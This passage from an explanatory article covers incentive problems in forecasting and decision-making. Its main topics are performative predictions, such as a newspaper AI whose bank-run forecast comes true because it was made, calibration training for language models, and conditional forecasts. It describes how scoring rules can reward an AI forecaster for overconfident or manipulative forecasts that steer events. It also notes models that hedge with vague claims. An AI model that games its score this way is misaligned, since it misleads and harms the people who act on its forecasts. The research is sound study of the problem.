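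The paper proves that the decision-maker chooses the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no adviser could gain by changing only their own forecast. This requires a second adviser, but the decision-maker never has to take a worse action on purpose. As with shares, the advisers do not have a strict incentive to be accurate about every option the decision-maker doesn't take.

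When the company can launch the same project many times, Boeken and colleagues suggest removing the advantage of predictable projects. Steering the company to B helps the adviser only by lowering $p(1-p)$, the part of the charge that applies even to an honest forecast. After two or more launches, the company can estimate that part and subtract it. Honest advice about A and dishonest advice that leads to B then both carry an average charge of zero. This removes the adviser's reason to lie about A but doesn't give it a reason to be honest.

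### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Sometimes a forecast changes what it predicts. Suppose the river town asks how likely flood damage is tomorrow, instead of how likely the river is to flood. On a day with a 30% flood risk, the town puts up its barriers if the forecast is above 10%, and there is no damage. If the forecast is 10% or less, the town leaves them down and the risk of damage is 30%, so no forecast can be right. A forecast just above 10% gets the best Brier score, with a penalty of only about 0.01.

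Researchers call forecasts that affect their own outcome performative. Boeken and colleagues show that asking for conditional forecasts can restore a correct answer. For example, "30% with the barriers down, 0% with them up" is right whatever the town does. But scoring only the forecast for the option the town chooses brings back the problem of the two projects. If the forecaster honestly reports a 2% risk, the town leaves the barriers down and the forecaster's average penalty is 0.0196. If the forecaster instead claims that the risk without barriers is 11%, the town puts them up, and the forecast of no damage earns a perfect score. Under this reward, the town would put up its barriers every day and pay 10 instead of 6.

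Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts without such conditions. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. If the AI says $p$, the chance of a run becomes

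$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The forecast comes true at 10%, 60% and 90%. The next table adds the average Brier penalty, calculated from this formula.

| Forecast of a bank run | Resulting chance of a run | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecaster scores best by announcing that a bank run is certain. The announcement makes a run almost certain, although a forecast of 10% would have been honest and left the bank fairly safe.

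The direction of the error depends on how the forecast affects the outcome. For the Brier score, the best forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, if there is one, satisfies

$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\left(p-\tfrac12\right),$$

where $f'(p)$ is how much the chance changes for each extra point in the forecast. A self-fulfilling forecast has a positive $f'$ and should be too far from 50%, so the score rewards overconfidence. A self-defeating one has a negative $f'$, and the score rewards hedging. Suppose 70% would be the honest forecast. If each extra point raises the true chance by 0.2 points, the best forecast is about 77%, and the resulting chance is 71%. If each extra point lowers it by 0.2 points, the best forecast is 67%, although the resulting chance is again about 71%.

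Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at the edge of the scale. They simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes and found an average distance of 0.10 between the forecast and the resulting probabilities, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another.

For yes/no questions, some scoring rules can make the error as small as one likes if the forecast's influence is limited. These rules are impractical because they make accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. If each percentage-point change in the forecast moves the outcome's probability by half a point and the error must stay below 0.01, a small error near 67% must be penalized roughly 360 times as heavily as one near 50%. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily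 small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the yes/no case and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

Another approach is to change the training method. Oesterheld and colleagues describe methods that fit each new forecast to the outcomes of the previous one, treating those outcomes as fixed. Under suitable conditions, these methods lead to honest forecasts. In the bank example, repeated fitting from a 50% forecast would end at 10%, while fitting from 70% would end at 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, but the starting forecast determines whether a run is likely.

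Most of the forecasting models described so far learned from past questions, whose outcomes they could not influence, so their training did not directly reward them for steering events. That would change if a developer kept training a widely used forecaster on the results of its own published forecasts.

### Rewarding what readers learn

Most people who ask a language model for advice read a few paragraphs and form their own view. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model by rewarding it for the accuracy of its readers' forecasts. A reader sees a paragraph from the model and gives probabilities for the answers to a related question, and the reward is the log score of that forecast. If a medical note gives "60% condition A, 30% condition B" and the reader adopts those figures, the note scores −0.51 if A is right and −1.20 if B is.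 A note that convinces the reader that A is certain scores 0 if A is right and minus infinity if it is not.

The researchers started with Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model. It wrote many paragraphs on each topic, and another model merged them into one summary. The summary stated its confidence in each claim based on how often the claim appeared, so if 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, it would express about 90% confidence. The researchers trained Llama on these summaries, and then used RL with trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Human readers would have been too slow for this, so the researchers simulated them in two steps. One model listed the possible answers in a paragraph, and another estimated the probability that a reader would assign to each.

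The comparison model was also based on Llama 2 7B, but it was rewarded in RL for writing text that contained the correct answer. Human and simulated readers made much better-calibrated forecasts with the new method, with equal or better accuracy. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions. Calibration was comparable to that of GPT-4, a much stronger model, although GPT-4 got far more answers right.

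The trained model also wrote biographies of 500 people, a task it had not been trained on. Its claims were more accurate and better calibrated than those of the comparison model. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from hedging, because Band and colleagues note that their models made more claims that were vague but correct. In a biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, the only claim the model presented as certain was that he had had "a profound impact" on Formula One cars. It gave 75% confidence that he had worked for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and listed his birthplace as uncertain, either Ireland or Scotland, although he was born in South Africa.

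These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than giving real advice. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, and many of the confidence statements were plain percentages. The answers to trivia questions also stay the same whatever the reader believes, so the model could not improve its score by changing events. If readers acted on the text and the reward depended only on the outcomes of the actions they took, the model would again have an incentive to steer them towards predictable choices.

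Later training for long texts has often rewarded the claims themselves. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with two such rewards. One is based on the share of claims that a checker can support, with bonuses for detail and relevance. The other is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction in the text and 0 otherwise. Alone, the second reward would encourage a model to say less, because a text with ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, has a 60% chance of being free of errors, compared with 77% for a text with five. Neither reward measures the probabilities a reader infers from the text.

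### Why conditional forecasts are hard to score

To choose between policies, a decision-maker needs to know what would happen under each one. Several companies, including Mantic, now sell AI forecasts that answer such conditional questions. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected steady improvement but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on these questions. The institute is working on a better measurement.

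A conditional question can be scored only if its condition is met. By the earlier estimate, it takes about 340 independent events to tell a true rate of 30% from one of 25%. If each condition has a 5% chance of being met, a researcher would need about 6,800 questions to get 340 results. Even then, no single case shows what would have happened under the other policy.

An accurate conditional forecast can also give the wrong impression of cause and effect. The river town puts up its barriers on days when the chance of a flood is 30% and leaves them down when it is 2%. The correct forecast for tomorrow is therefore 30% if the town puts up its barriers and 2% if it leaves them down. Anyone who read these numbers as the effects of the decision would conclude that barriers cause floods. If the town decided by tossing a coin, both forecasts would be 16%. Choosing at random tests every option and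 also breaks the link between the decision and the circumstances that would otherwise prompt it.

As a possible alternative, Alexander describes asking AI forecasters about many combinations of circumstances and comparing cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes/no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a team of people but not for a model. The method depends on someone including the circumstances that matter, and Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

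Simulated worlds make such studies possible. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play it many times to compare the range of outcomes with and without the change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) is a benchmark for forecasts about simulated worlds. Without a simulator, researchers may have to use a weaker test. *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026) predicts how a series of numbers would continue under hypothetical conditions. It proposes checking whether the forecast fits the past data and the stated condition, but a forecast could pass that check and still be wrong about what would have happened.
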